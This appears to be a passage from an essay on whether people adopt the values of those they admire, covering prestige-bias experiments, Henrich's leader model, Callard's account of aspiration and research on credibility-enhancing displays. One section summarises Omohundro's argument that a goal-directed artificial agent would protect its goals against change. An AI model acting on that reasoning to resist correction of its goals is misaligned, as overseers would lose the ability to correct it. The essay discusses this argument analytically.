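Quiz players had to choose between seeing scores and seeing copy counts, so looking at copy counts meant giving up the more useful scores. Participants in the dot experiment saw both accuracy and copy counts, so they lost nothing by considering both. The quiz copy counts could also add almost nothing to the scores, because they only reflected those scores, which already covered 40 questions. In the dot experiment, accuracy covered ten trials at most, while the copy counts went back to the start of copying and so also reflected earlier performances that the table no longer showed.

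Those traces were useful because it is hard to tell from a few trials who is better. If one participant is right 75% of the time and another 60%, they will get the same result on a single trial 55% of the time, and the worse one will do better 15% of the time. Even over ten trials, the worse participant will do as well or better about 30% of the time. Someone choosing between them therefore has good reason to look at what the rest of the group has concluded.

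Participants in the dot experiment also had to copy someone, which made the counts grow quickly. Quiz players could answer for themselves, and 68 of the 225 who finished never copied anyone. The dot experiment shows whom people follow when they must follow someone, so it probably overstates a popular person's influence over people who are free to ignore everyone.

### Whether evolution would favour such a strong response

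Morgan and colleagues also simulated how sensitivity to prestige might evolve. Groups of 20 people with different abilities repeatedly chose whom to defer to, and those who deferred to more able people had more offspring. After 5,000 generations, the power for prestige had settled at around 3 and the power for accuracy at around 20, compared with experimental estimates of 2.76 and 22.35. The researchers regard this close match as evidence that sensitivity to prestige is an evolved adaptation.

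The match shows that the participants' response was close to one that works well in this kind of task. People could have arrived at that response by learning from experience how far to trust popularity, or by thinking about it. The simulation is more useful as a standard for judging whether people follow popularity too much, and by that standard they didn't. In the simulation, giving more weight to prestige than to accuracy always worked better, but participants did so only when they saw a single trial. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people are cautious because prestige in everyday life often reflects irrelevant things, a factor the simulation left out.

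That caution doesn't always stop people from relying on an outdated reputation. Morgan and colleagues cite research on online programming competitions, where entrants were more likely to copy people who had done well earlier, even when someone else's current program was better.

Some societies have customs that slow the loop. Aché hunters play down their success by leaving a kill outside the camp for others to find later, which helps keep any one man from gaining too much standing. But if this also makes it harder to know who killed what, a hunter's standing may be a poorer guide to his skill.

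## The difference between going along with someone and adopting their values

The experiments and simulations so far mostly counted whom people copied and how often. Someone who copies a popular player's answer about coloured dots may never think of it again. To find out whether admired people pass on their values, researchers have to look at what followers do later, in other settings, when acting on those values means giving something up.

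### An honest apprentice

An apprentice carpenter might work for a master who tells customers when cheaper wood would do and points out flaws they would have missed. After a year, the apprentice might do the same. He may have come to believe that people shouldn't deceive one another. But he may only want to keep his job, or he may have copied the master's way of talking to customers just as he copied his way of holding a plane, or he may have noticed that honest workshops get more orders. He behaves the same way in the workshop in all these cases, so we would have to see him in other situations to tell which is true.

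One test of whether an apprentice has adopted his master's honesty is whether it lasts once the master has gone. If the master retires and the apprentice starts hiding flaws, he was probably honest out of fear or a wish to please. The test works only if the apprentice believes the master can no longer see him. Henrich and colleagues report that some Melanesian Big Men became powerful ancestor spirits after death, as people retold and enlarged the stories about them. A follower who thinks such a spirit can still see him has as much reason to comply as before.

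Another test is whether honesty guides the apprentice in new cases. Say he sells a mule that goes lame on long journeys. The master never mentioned mules, so a routine for dealing with furniture customers doesn't cover this sale, but if the apprentice values honesty, he will see that he should tell the buyer about the lameness. If he hides it, he may still have adopted a narrower value, such as the view that a craftsman shouldn't cheat people who pay for his work. In that case, we would still expect him to be honest with customers in a different workshop.

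The last test is whether he will give up anything to stay honest. Telling the truth is often good business when customers come back, so his answer reveals more when a traveller who will never return asks whether a chair is oak and the truth will lose the sale. The loss shouldn't be extreme, because a man who lies to feed his children may still value honesty and be ashamed of the lie.

An apprentice who is honest only in the workshop, when the master is nearby, fails the test of new cases and hasn't yet faced the other two. He has copied the master's conduct, but nothing so far shows that he has adopted the value behind it. Even if he passed all three tests, his honesty might not have come from the master, since he could have been honest before they met. To find out, one would need to know what he was like at the start, or how the apprentices of a less honest master turned out.

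### A model of leaders and followers

Whether copied behaviour lasts can affect a whole society. In their 2015 paper on Big Men, Henrich and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask whether admired leaders could make people more cooperative without punishment, reputation or repeated dealings between the same people.

Each generation in the model begins with children learning a rule, either "always help on the turtle hunt" or "never help". They learn it by copying an adult, and adults who did well are more likely to be copied. The children grow up and form random groups of *n* people, each with one high-status leader. The leader acts first, following the rule learned in childhood. Anyone who helps pays a cost *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares equally, including those who did nothing. A helper therefore gets back *b/n* of what he produces, so his net cost is:

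C = c − b/n

The model deals only with cases where C is positive, so that helping leaves the helper worse off unless others help too.

Each follower then copies the leader's action with probability *p*, and otherwise acts on his own childhood rule. In the basic version, a follower who copies the leader also permanently adopts the leader's rule. Finally, everyone collects their payoff, and the next generation of children decides whom to copy.

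It seems that helping should die out, because a follower who stays idle gets the same share as the others without the cost. But followers who have copied the same leader resemble one another, much as relatives do, so helpers tend to find themselves among other helpers. If R measures this resemblance, helping spreads when:

b × R > C

For a group of *n*, the model's assumptions give:

R = (n − 1)/n × [(2/n) × p + ((n − 2)/n) × p²]

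The first term in the brackets covers pairs of the leader and a follower, who match if the follower copied, which has probability *p*. The second covers pairs of followers, who match only if both copied the leader, which has probability *p* × *p*. In a large group nearly every pair consists of two followers, so R is very close to *p*². If followers copy their leader half the time, R is 0.25, as among half-brothers. If they copy slightly more than 70% of the time, R is 0.5, as among full siblings.

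The table uses these formulas to show how many times its cost a contribution must yield in total before helping can spread.

| Chance of copying the leader (p) | Group of 5 | Group of 20 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A leader with little influence can support cooperation only in a small group or when the benefits of cooperating are extremely large. Group size hardly matters if followers nearly always copy the leader. Henrich and colleagues kept the leader's influence (*p*) the same in groups of every size, although they think it plausible that a leader loses influence as the group grows. Influence could also increase with group size, since attention from a crowd is a sign of prestige.

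In the model, followers copy an idle leader as readily as a hard-working one. Helping spreads only because groups of helpers do better than groups of idlers and because children copy adults who have done well.

### Copying that doesn't last

In a second version of the model, a follower who copies the leader may later go back to what he learned as a child. The probability that the copied rule lasts is *s*, for how well it "sticks". In a large group, the resemblance among followers is then:

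R = s × p²

With *p* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.25, so the followers are about as alike as half-siblings. If every copied rule had lasted, R would have been 0.49, and they would have been nearly as alike as full siblings. The formula includes *p* twice because both followers must have copied the leader on the day, but *s* only once because only the follower who passes the rule on needs to have kept it.

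If nothing lasts, *s* is zero and so is R. Helping then can't spread in a large group, however readily followers obey. For example, if one follower is raised to help and another in the same group is raised to stay idle, both work when they go along with a hard-working leader, and both get the same share. The leader's influence therefore gives no advantage to the follower who holds the cooperative rule. When they act on their own rules, the first spends effort on helping and the second doesn't. Over many hunts the follower raised to help ends up worse off, so fewer children copy him.

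A leader who helps has a slightly greater advantage in a small group. He gets a share of all the work he inspires, and in a group of five, leaders are a fifth of the adults whom children might copy. This advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the group's size.

It makes no difference whether followers go along out of respect, fear or hope of a favour in return. High-ranking monkeys and apes can't generate much cooperation, and Henrich and colleagues suggest this may be because others yield to them but show little sign of picking up lasting habits from them. The researchers also accept that if people kept nothing they copied from prestigious leaders, the model would predict little cooperation among humans either. Some experiments on generosity have found effects lasting for weeks, much longer than a hunt but much shorter than the generation over which the model measures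 *s*.

The model implies that a leader's example can't sustain cooperation in a large group by itself unless followers keep some of what they copy. This doesn't mean that a large society needs everyone to share its leaders' values, because Henrich and colleagues deliberately left out punishment and reputation. A tax office, for example, can collect money from people who don't admire it.

The trait in the model is also narrower than a value. "Always help on the turtle hunt" lasts and requires some sacrifice, but a follower can apply it in only one kind of situation. So *s* represents the first of the apprentice's tests, and nothing in the model represents the test of new cases.

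Henrich and colleagues also asked how natural selection would affect leaders and followers once helping had spread this way. In groups of more than about 50, genes that made leaders more helpful would spread if *b* × *p* were greater than C. This condition is easier to meet than the one for followers, because it depends on each follower copying the leader, not on pairs of followers matching. The advantage disappears if the same genes also make followers more helpful, since many followers would then be worse off for every leader who gained. This effect is much weaker in small groups, so the researchers predict that prestigious leaders will be especially generous there, which would make them better people to copy.

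Among followers, selection turned out to favor neither copying the leader nor ignoring him. Where nearly everyone already helps, both kinds of follower behave the same way, so ignoring the leader brings no advantage. If working out when not to copy took even slight effort, that effort would be a disadvantage, and the habit of copying would persist. This explains how the habit could survive for generations, but not why a person who already cares about something would let a leader change that.

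### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives a reason to expect that it wouldn't. His argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is about artificial agents, but it applies to anything that chooses actions by how well they serve its goals.

The argument represents an agent's goals as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent considering new goals has only its present ones to judge them by. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist, who suggests that it should want to burn them. Suppose it would save a hundred books with its present goals and burn a hundred with the new ones. Its later self would enjoy the fires, but judged by its present goals, that enjoyment has no value and the change is a disaster, so the agent refuses.

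This applies only to what an agent ultimately wants. The agent would still welcome better knowledge and skills, because they help it get more of what it already wants. A novice who wants meat has good reason to learn shooting from the best hunter, but no reason to adopt the hunter's belief that meat should be shared, unless sharing would bring him more of it. If the carpenter's apprentice cares only about money, he should imitate his master's honesty when it pays or when the master is watching, and keep his old aim. In the model's terms, he would be a follower with a high *p* and an *s* of zero.

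Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, an agent might have a goal that refers to its own goals, such as wanting the utility function stored inside it to have a particular value. Second, a complicated utility function might take up so much storage that the agent would delete parts it never expected to use. Third, an agent could commit itself to retaliating against anyone who harmed it by adding a desire to do so, even when retaliating would also hurt the agent. If it let others see this desire, they would be less likely to attack. Omohundro credits this third exception to Carl Shulman.

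Commitment could also give people a selfish reason to become honest. If the master could tell real honesty from a performance, he would trust only an honest apprentice with the cash box, so an apprentice who wanted money might benefit from becoming honest. But if nobody can see the difference, the apprentice can gain the same trust more easily by pretending.

People resist changes to their values much as the argument predicts. The philosopher Agnes Callard gives several examples in "The Problem of Self-Creation", a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018). They include people who see their indifference to art as part of being unpretentious, and adults without children who value the freedom to devote themselves to work, friends or travel. Such people would see coming to love art or wanting children as partly a loss.

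Omohundro's book-lover, however, already knows exactly what it wants. Omohundro expects that real systems may start with goals buried in a complicated program, and that they will work to make those goals clear. A young person who hasn't yet decided what matters is in a similar position and has less to protect.

### Learning to care about something new

Callard writes about aspiration, by which she means working to acquire a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who wants to appreciate classical music and relies on motives and tricks that someone who loved music wouldn't need. The student cares about her teacher's approval, promises to meet a friend at the concert so that she can't back out, and pinches herself to stay awake there.

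Callard's earlier essay *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls the student's reason for going "proleptic", meaning that she acts on it while aware that she doesn't yet properly appreciate what she is pursuing. She can explain part of the reason now, perhaps by mentioning the chocolate bar she has promised herself at the end of the opera, but the rest will make full sense only to the person she is trying to become.

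Callard contrasts this student with a medical patient. The patient doesn't know how to cure herself, but she knows she wants to be cured, and she can leave the treatment to her doctor. The student can't be certain she wants what she is working towards, and her teacher can't appreciate music on her behalf. So she relies on the teacher's judgement while she develops her own. Callard compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually replaces a helper's support with her own balance.

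An apprentice who aspires to be honest will therefore fail some of the tests at first. With the master away, he may lie to a difficult customer, just as an apprentice who only wants to keep his job would. One lie can't distinguish the two, but their behavior over several years should. The aspiring apprentice will need less and less supervision, notice more situations in which honesty is at stake, and accept larger losses for it. The other will need as much supervision at the end as at the beginning. After a lie, the aspiring apprentice may also go back to the customer to put it right, while the other may hope the master never hears of it.

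Callard, adapting an argument from Galen Strawson, raises a philosophical difficulty with saying that people change their own values. If a new value follows from values a person already has, the person is only working out what she already cared about. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or through someone else's influence, and she didn't bring it about. Omohundro's agent fits this account well, because it accepts changes of the first kind and resists the rest.

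In Callard's view, the difficulty comes from assuming that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. The music student instead looks up to the person she hopes to become, and judges her present efforts by how close they come to being like that person. Her love of music will be new, because she couldn't have derived it from what she cared about before. But it won't be an accident, because her partial understanding of music has guided her towards it. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, since the student's present thoughts and desires move her, and the later self only provides the standard by which they succeed or fail.

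Pinching yourself to stay awake at a concert is normally a sign that you don't appreciate it. Callard argues that when a music student does this, it counts as a response to the music's worth only because she is trying to become someone who can listen without it. This is Callard's answer to the objection that the music itself guides the student, so her later self isn't needed to explain what she is doing. Similarly, if an apprentice tells the truth to win his master's praise, whether this is a step towards honesty depends on whether he is trying to become someone who would tell the truth without the praise.

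Callard defends the possibility of such changes mainly by pointing out that they happen. Adults develop passions for food, politics or philosophy long after leaving their parents' homes, and she finds it implausible that either accident or an earlier commitment explains them all. Someone who shares Strawson's doubts could reply that every case is some mixture of accident and earlier commitment. People who have changed in this way are also unreliable judges of whether the change was good. A man who learned from a gang to enjoy cruelty may see his gentler self as a poor first attempt at the person he is now.

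Aspiration also takes effort, but people acquire many values without trying to. Callard accepts that other people manage our ethical development in early childhood. A small child has few settled values and isn't deciding whether to adopt new ones. An adult may also come to share an admired colleague's standards without planning to. Callard's account explains how someone could knowingly take part in changing their own values, but it may cover only a small part of what people take from those they admire.

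### Aiming at a value without being able to define it

The apprentice has to aim at honesty before he properly understands it. *Exemplarist virtue theory*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's approach to ethics, suggests how he could. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), she starts from the way people talk about gold. For thousands of years nobody knew its atomic structure, but people could still refer to gold by pointing at some and meaning whatever was the same stuff. She proposes that "good person" works in a similar way. Good people are people "like that", and people pick out the examples through admiration.

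On this view the apprentice doesn't need a definition of honesty, because he can try to be like the master in whatever makes the master admirable. Admiration also attracts him to the master's way of living, which a definition wouldn't do. This bears on Omohundro's argument, because the apprentice wants to be like the master before he can say what that would involve. He hasn't calculated that an honest life will bring him more of what he already wanted.

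Zagzebski adds that not everyone has to be able to recognise gold, as long as some people can and the rest rely on them. Prestige bias depends on the same arrangement.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to mistakes. Chemists can test a piece of metal and show that people were wrong to call it gold, but there is no such test for a good person, and what people admire varies between societies and periods. Zagzebski relies on admiration that survives reflection, which should remove some errors. But people reflect using values they already have, so a group that has always admired ruthless men may still admire them after careful thought. People can also admire traits that have nothing to do with goodness. The novice admires the hunter's aim and can't judge the hunter's character from it, even if he picks up both because he copies traits in bundles.

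*Beyond admiration*, a 2024 critique, questions whether admiration is enough to make people change. Zagzebski treats admiration as a pleasant emotion and assumes that Aristotle saw emulation in much the same way, but in the *Rhetoric* he describes emulation as mostly unpleasant. It combines admiration with distress at seeing people like us enjoy valued things that we could have too. This distress would help explain why some admirers try to change themselves. It would also mean that the apprentice is more likely to emulate someone a few years ahead of him than a saint, whose goodness may seem out of reach.

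### Whether the learner is serving an older goal

Someone who accepts Omohundro's argument can say that the apprentice's goals never changed. He always wanted to live well, or to be a person worth respecting, and the master showed him that honesty was part of that. Only his beliefs about how to reach the goal changed, and an agent that protects its goals has no reason to resist better beliefs.

Some people change their lives completely but have very little to learn about what they want. Callard discusses one such case, a banker whom the philosopher Jean Hampton had read about in the newspapers. As a teenager he wanted to be a clown, but his parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked in Silicon Valley and ended up at an investment bank on Wall Street. One day he realised that he might die without having gone to clown school, and he resigned.

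Other people start with a general aim and fill in the details later. Callard's example is someone who wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided between something exciting and something relaxing. He already knows he should finish his work in the afternoon, because he won't enjoy either kind of evening with work left to do. In Callard's view, an aspiring person's ignorance of her aim also limits how well she can explain the steps she takes toward it. The music student can say she is buying a bus pass to get to class, but she can't fully explain why she is taking the class, so she can't fully explain the bus pass either. She also needs others to tell her whether she is making progress, whereas the man with the free evening can judge that for himself.

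Needing other people's judgement is weaker evidence that a person's goal is indefinite than Callard suggests. Someone who wants to be healthy may depend on a doctor to tell her whether her blood pressure is too high, but that doesn't make her goal any less definite. Someone who wants to live well may depend on wiser people in the same way.

A better test is whether the apprentice stays honest after he stops trusting the master. Suppose he discovers that the master has been cheating customers for years. If honesty was only his best guess about how to live well, based on the master's example, he has lost most of his evidence and should become less committed to it. If he has come to care about honesty for its own sake, he will condemn the master for cheating. This test is harder to pass than staying honest after the master retires, because the apprentice may still admire a retired master.

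It still may not settle the matter, since the apprentice could have seen for himself by then that honest people live better. A clearer test would be a case where honesty made his life worse by every standard he had before he met the master. If he stayed honest even then, his old goals would explain very little. One could still say that he had always wanted to live well in some sense that included honesty, but a goal that general would fit almost anything he did, even joining a gang and learning to despise honest men.

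Making the goal so general also removes the prediction that made Omohundro's argument interesting. His book-lover turns the arsonist away because it has something definite to lose. If it wanted only to care about whatever was most worth caring about, it would have a reason to listen when the arsonist argued that burning books was worthwhile. Such an agent could keep its deepest goal while changing nearly everything it did, depending on whom it trusted to tell it what was worthwhile.

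## Evidence that people take on the values of those they admire

Few studies come close to showing that people keep a value they learned from someone else, act on it when that requires a sacrifice, and apply it in new situations. Many record one choice, made minutes after watching someone else choose. Others ask people what they like or intend to do, but answering doesn't commit them to acting that way. Behavior that requires people to give up food or money, or to make an effort, is better evidence. The best evidence would be a standard that people learned from someone they admired and still apply years later, in situations that person never faced.

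### Children, toys and crackers

In 2012, Chudek and colleagues published what they believed were the first direct tests of prestige bias in children. In one experiment, 23 three- and four-year-olds watched a video of two women playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders then watched one woman for ten seconds and ignored the other. Next, the children saw each woman separately use a new toy, choose between two coloured drinks and give an object a made-up name, and they faced the same choices themselves. They also chose between two crackers, but they had seen the women's cracker preferences before the bystanders appeared.

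The bystanders' attention multiplied the odds that a child would copy a woman by 2.37 (95% interval 1.22 to 4.58). Odds ratios like this make the effect look bigger than it is. If the women were otherwise equally appealing, the children copied the watched woman about 61% of the time and the ignored one 39%. The odds ratio was 8.25 for the new toy and 4.09 for food and drink together, but both intervals began barely above 1, the value that would mean no effect, and the toy's ran up to 59. Attention had no clear effect on which object the children gave the new name to.

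The food and drink result is the most relevant to values because the bystanders had watched the woman play, not eat. If children pick up tastes from someone who drew attention for something else, they might pick up her standards too. Two later papers differ on whether the evidence supports this.

Henrich and colleagues, including two of the experiment's researchers, report that seeing people watch a woman use a toy made children 13 times as likely to copy how she used another toy and four times as likely to copy her choice of food or drink. These figures are ratios of odds, not of likelihoods. The figure of 13 matches a version of the analysis that also adjusted for the child's age and sex and the order in which the women appeared. An odds ratio of 13 would mean that children copied the watched woman about 78% of the time.

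Jiménez and Mesoudi rely instead on a second experiment, with 48 children. Some saw three bystanders watch a woman draw and build things, and others saw them watch a woman eat and drink. All the children then had two tests with objects and two with food or drink. They copied the watched woman about 69% of the time in tests of the same kind as the activity they had seen her do, and about 52% of the time in the other tests, which is indistinguishable from chance. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that the experiment doesn't support the idea that prestige carries over from one kind of activity to another.

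The second experiment deserves more weight. Chudek and colleagues designed it to answer this question, tested twice as many children and varied the order of the tasks. It doesn't rule out a small effect in one direction, from objects to food. Children who had seen others watch a woman use objects leaned slightly towards her choice of food, while children who had seen others watch her with food leaned slightly away from her way of using objects, but chance could explain both results. The researchers speculate that children may take skill at a hard task as a sign of skill at an easier one, but not the reverse.

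The children also showed no sign of admiring the woman they copied. They were no more likely to choose her as a playmate. When asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 of the 48 children picked one of the women, and only 12 of those 22 picked the right one. Bystanders' attention can evidently steer a child's choice even when the child can't report any respect for the person being watched. Most of these tests recorded a momentary choice, and one recorded a stated preference about which of two drinks was yummier. They don't show whether a child would have made the same choice the next day.

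### Learning a rule from an expert or a majority

People learn much of what they value as rules about the right way to behave. They might reasonably take such rules from the whole group and turn to an outstanding individual only for skills. Burdett, Lucas and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?* with 80 children aged four to seven at Edinburgh Zoo.

The children first saw one woman solve three wooden puzzles that another woman failed to solve. They then watched the woman who had solved them work a new box one way three times, while three other women, whose ability they knew nothing about, each worked it once another way. Half the children were trying to get a prize out of the box. The experimenter didn't mention a prize to the other half and told them the box was for "fepping" or "blicking". These children had already learned on a practice box that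 there was a right way, which brought smiles and applause, and a wrong way, which brought frowning faces, thumbs down and boos.

Each child had a turn with two boxes, and most copied the same source both times. When there was a prize, 16 of the 40 children copied the expert on both boxes, 14 copied the majority on both, and ten copied each source once. When there was a rule, the numbers were 19, 12 and nine. If the children had chosen at random, about 20 in each group would have copied each source once. The researchers had expected children to prefer the majority when there was a rule, but the difference between the groups was no larger than chance would produce.

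One capable person therefore had about as much influence over the "right way" as three people of unknown ability. But the "right way" here was a way to work a box, described with a made-up verb, "fep". Burdett and colleagues considered testing something more like table manners, but decided against it because they couldn't have compared manners directly with getting a prize. The expert had also shown skill at puzzles, so a child might have copied her to work the box properly. And the children chose within minutes and gave up nothing by choosing. A child objecting when somebody else fepped the other way would be better evidence that she had taken on a rule.

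Burdett and colleagues also cite research that bears more directly on values, in which five-year-olds expected a person who had named objects correctly to be more helpful or generous in a different task. Children who take competence as a sign of good character have a reason to learn conduct from someone who has shown only skill.

### Giving up good fish in Fiji

Villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji get most of their protein from the reef, where large fish can carry ciguatera toxins. These toxins may cause months of illness and occasionally death, and they can also harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) surveyed 60 adults in three villages, and 58% said they had been poisoned at least once. Local taboos forbid pregnant women from eating the most toxic kinds of seafood, and more than 87% of the women interviewed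 reported these taboos.

The taboos appear to reduce poisoning. Women recalled 0.070 poisonings a year when they were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 0.048 during the last 28 weeks of pregnancy (about 30% fewer) and 0.027 while breastfeeding (about 60% fewer). The researchers compared the same women at different times because too few women ignored the taboos to form a comparison group.

Following these taboos is far stronger behavioral evidence than choosing a cracker, because villagers prize turtle and moray eel, and a pregnant woman who avoids them gives up good food for months. The taboos have also lasted. In the early 1930s, an anthropologist at the opposite end of Fiji recorded pregnancy taboos that had the same Fijian name and covered both animals.

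It is harder to say how much of this comes from admired women. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that almost a third of the women said they had learned taboos from elders, besides the quarter who named wise women, but the main teachers were older female relatives. Henrich and Henrich's theory allows for this. While useful taboos are still rare, learners have to look beyond the family to find them. Once nearly everyone follows them, a mother teaches much the same taboos as a wise woman does, so few daughters need to look further. The influence of admired women would then be visible mainly where they disagreed with the family, so a woman who dropped her mother's rule for a wise woman's would be better evidence of it than many women who had heard the same rule from both.

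The women also presumably wanted healthy babies before they learned the taboo on moray eels. They learn from a taboo how to protect a child, so accepting it is more like learning a fact than coming to care about something new. Villagers believe that breaking a taboo brings social or supernatural punishment, and in a village of 100 to 250 people it would be hard to eat turtle in secret. A woman could therefore keep the taboos without taking on any new values.

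### Generous examples

Generosity is a better test, because generous people give something up for others and may get nothing in return. Henrich and colleagues cite many experiments in which people who had watched someone act for the good of others were more likely to do so themselves. In laboratories, they cooperated more in groups, gave more away and were more willing to punish unfair offers. In everyday settings, they were more likely to help stranded motorists, volunteer, give blood and donate to charity. Some of the laboratory games were anonymous and played only once, so participants could expect nothing in return.

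This behaviour requires personal sacrifice, and where the effects lasted for weeks, people may have begun to adopt it as a standard. Henrich and colleagues use these experiments to argue that people learn such behaviour by watching others, but that doesn't settle whether admired people have more influence than anyone else. A driver who sees a stranger stop for a broken-down car is reminded that she could stop too, and may conclude that people in the area expect it, even if she has no opinion of the stranger.

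The same difficulty arises when someone prominent appears to change what a community wants. Suppose a woman becomes head of a village council, and more girls then want to finish school. They may admire her and hope to be like her. They may only have learned that a woman can hold such a job, which makes schooling more useful for something they already wanted. Or she may have made the school easier to reach by having the road repaired. Even the girls who admire her may want her position without sharing her values. To isolate the effect of admiration, researchers would have to compare villages where equally visible women held the same office and did the same work, but people respected them to different degrees.

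Henrich and colleagues cite the actor and director Angelina Jolie as an example of the power of prestige. She wrote in the *New York Times* about having both breasts removed after learning that she carried a genetic variant linked to breast cancer. Thousands of women in five countries then sought genetic screening, and the demand continued for more than six months. Jolie has no medical training, so her fame probably mattered, but it may have done so mainly by bringing the news to many people. Women who already wanted to avoid cancer learned about a test, and they would have had the same reason to take it if they had disliked Jolie.

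An experiment could hold information and visibility constant and vary only admiration. Two groups would watch the same person give away the same share of a prize. Beforehand, one group would hear that people who know her respect her greatly, and the other would hear that they think little of her. Weeks later, someone with no apparent link to the experiment would give every participant a chance to be generous in a different way, with nobody watching. If the first group took that chance more often, admiration would have helped pass on something close to a value, unless the second group had suspected her of giving the money away for show.

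### Why actions persuade more than words

People who learn values from those they admire are easy to exploit. A respected hunter could tell the young men that a good man shares his meat, and then eat what they bring him. Joseph Henrich proposed that learners protect themselves by looking for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would leave someone worse off if they did not hold the belief or value they profess. Henrich (2007) set out the theory in a working paper, *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, and a journal published a version in 2009. He applied the theory to ordinary acts as well as extreme ones such as martyrdom and animal sacrifice.

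Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, retell the theory's standard example, in which one person tries to convince another that a mushroom is safe. Anyone can say it is safe, but eating it is more convincing, because the mushroom won't harm a person who is right to think it safe and might kill a person who is lying.

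Seeing someone act on a value can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than hearing him praise it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a novice starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a hunter sincerely values sharing. If all sincere hunters would praise sharing, but so would 90% of insincere ones, hearing the hunter praise it raises that chance only to about 53%. If 80% of sincere hunters would still give away most of a kill after a bad week, compared with 10% of insincere ones, then seeing him do so raises it to about 90%.

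The calculation depends on the act being harder for an insincere person. According to Henrich and colleagues, Melanesian Big Men give things away to create debts that extend their own influence. An ambitious man would do this whether or not he valued generosity, so his gifts are weak evidence of his values. A display also shows only that someone is sincere, so learners who rely on displays may avoid hypocrites but have no protection against sincere fanatics. A man who eats a poisonous mushroom by mistake sincerely believes it is safe, and anyone who copies him will be poisoned too.

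### Solar panels in Connecticut

*Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018) tested the theory on a campaign in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents. In each town, a volunteer organiser encouraged others to install solar panels. Organisers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't. A near-final draft of the same work, by Kraft-Todd and colleagues, covered 56 towns and put the difference at 38%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

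Organisers who installed panels may have been keener, or may have lived in towns with better installation firms. Kraft-Todd and colleagues dealt with this by using the organisers' roofs, because whether a roof gets enough sun affects whether its owner can install panels but should have nothing to do with the owner's enthusiasm. In the draft, a simple comparison found about 19 more installations in towns whose organiser had installed panels than in the others. When the researchers used only the differences that came from roofs, the estimate was about 27. This method would mislead if organisers with shady roofs tended to live in shady towns, but the result of the simple comparison held up after the researchers allowed for the number of suitable homes in each town.

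Three further experiments, with 1,805 people in all, tested why the organisers' own panels mattered. In the first, participants read an appeal from an organiser who had or had not chosen to install panels through the programme. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own willingness to install at 5.06 on average if he had and 3.97 if he hadn't.

In the second experiment, participants also imagined overhearing the organiser say in confidence what he really thought of home solar power. Their willingness averaged 4.89 when he believed in the panels but had not installed any, and 2.46 when he had installed them but did not believe in them. People were mainly going by what they thought he believed, and in the first experiment his actions had been their best evidence of that. They were not simply punishing hypocrisy, because they preferred the advice of a man who didn't follow it himself to that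 of a man who followed it without believing in it.

The campaign led residents to spend money on panels, but with subsidies, most households start saving money within a few years. A resident who saw the organiser install panels may have decided they were a good investment and bought some without caring more about the climate than before. The experiments don't fully separate financial reasons from concern for the climate, because the questions about the organiser's beliefs covered benefits to himself as well as to society.

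The third experiment comes closer to testing values because it included behaviour that brings little benefit to the person doing it, such as buying carbon offsets for flights and wearing a mask in public when ill. Participants again said they were more willing to do these things if the organiser did them too, though the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment (0.33 standard deviations compared with 0.75). They did not have to act on their stated intentions.

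Bollinger and colleagues show what made some organisers more convincing than others, but they didn't test the effect of admiration directly by comparing organisers whom residents admired with organisers they didn't. The campaign mostly recruited town officials, managers and members of clean energy groups, because they were well connected.

### Devout parents and disgraced priests in Ireland

Religious commitments can last a lifetime and affect many kinds of decision, so they are more like values than a choice of crackers or solar panels is. After three decades of revelations about child abuse and its concealment, many people in Ireland lost respect for the priests who had taught them. In *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, Turpin and Willard used a 2017 survey of 247 Irish adults baptised as Catholics to see who had kept their religion.

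To measure displays, they asked people how much their parents or guardians had done things such as going to Mass, making sacrifices for their religion and treating others fairly because of it. To measure contempt for the clergy, they asked people to estimate what percentage of priests had abused children. The scores for displays, doctrine and morality in the table are averages on seven-point scales.

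| | Catholics who accept Church teaching | Catholics who reject Church teaching | Ex-Catholics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 97 | 60 | 90 |
| Parents' religious displays | 5.39 | 4.88 | 3.81 |
| Estimated share of priests who had abused children | 20.3% | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| Believe in God | 99% | 100% | 23% |
| Belief in Catholic doctrine | 5.18 | 3.80 | 1.52 |
| Agreement with Catholic morality | 3.40 | 1.88 | 1.57 |

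People who remembered more displays were much less likely to have left Catholicism altogether, with odds 65% lower for each standard deviation increase in displays (95% interval 45% to 78%). Displays had no clear association with whether people rejected the Church's teaching but still called themselves Catholic. People who gave higher estimates of abuse were more likely to have rejected the teaching, whether or not they still called themselves Catholic. Nearly everyone who answered a question about schooling had attended a Catholic school, so most of these people had heard the doctrines many times. Turpin and Willard conclude that talk alone isn't enough to pass on religious belief reliably.

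The 60 Catholics who had given up much of the Church's teaching had a low opinion of the clergy, but all of them still believed in God. Within each group, estimates of abuse had no clear association with belief in God, as we would expect if their faith no longer depended on trusting priests. It may never have depended on priests very much, since many of them had also seen their parents practise the religion at home.

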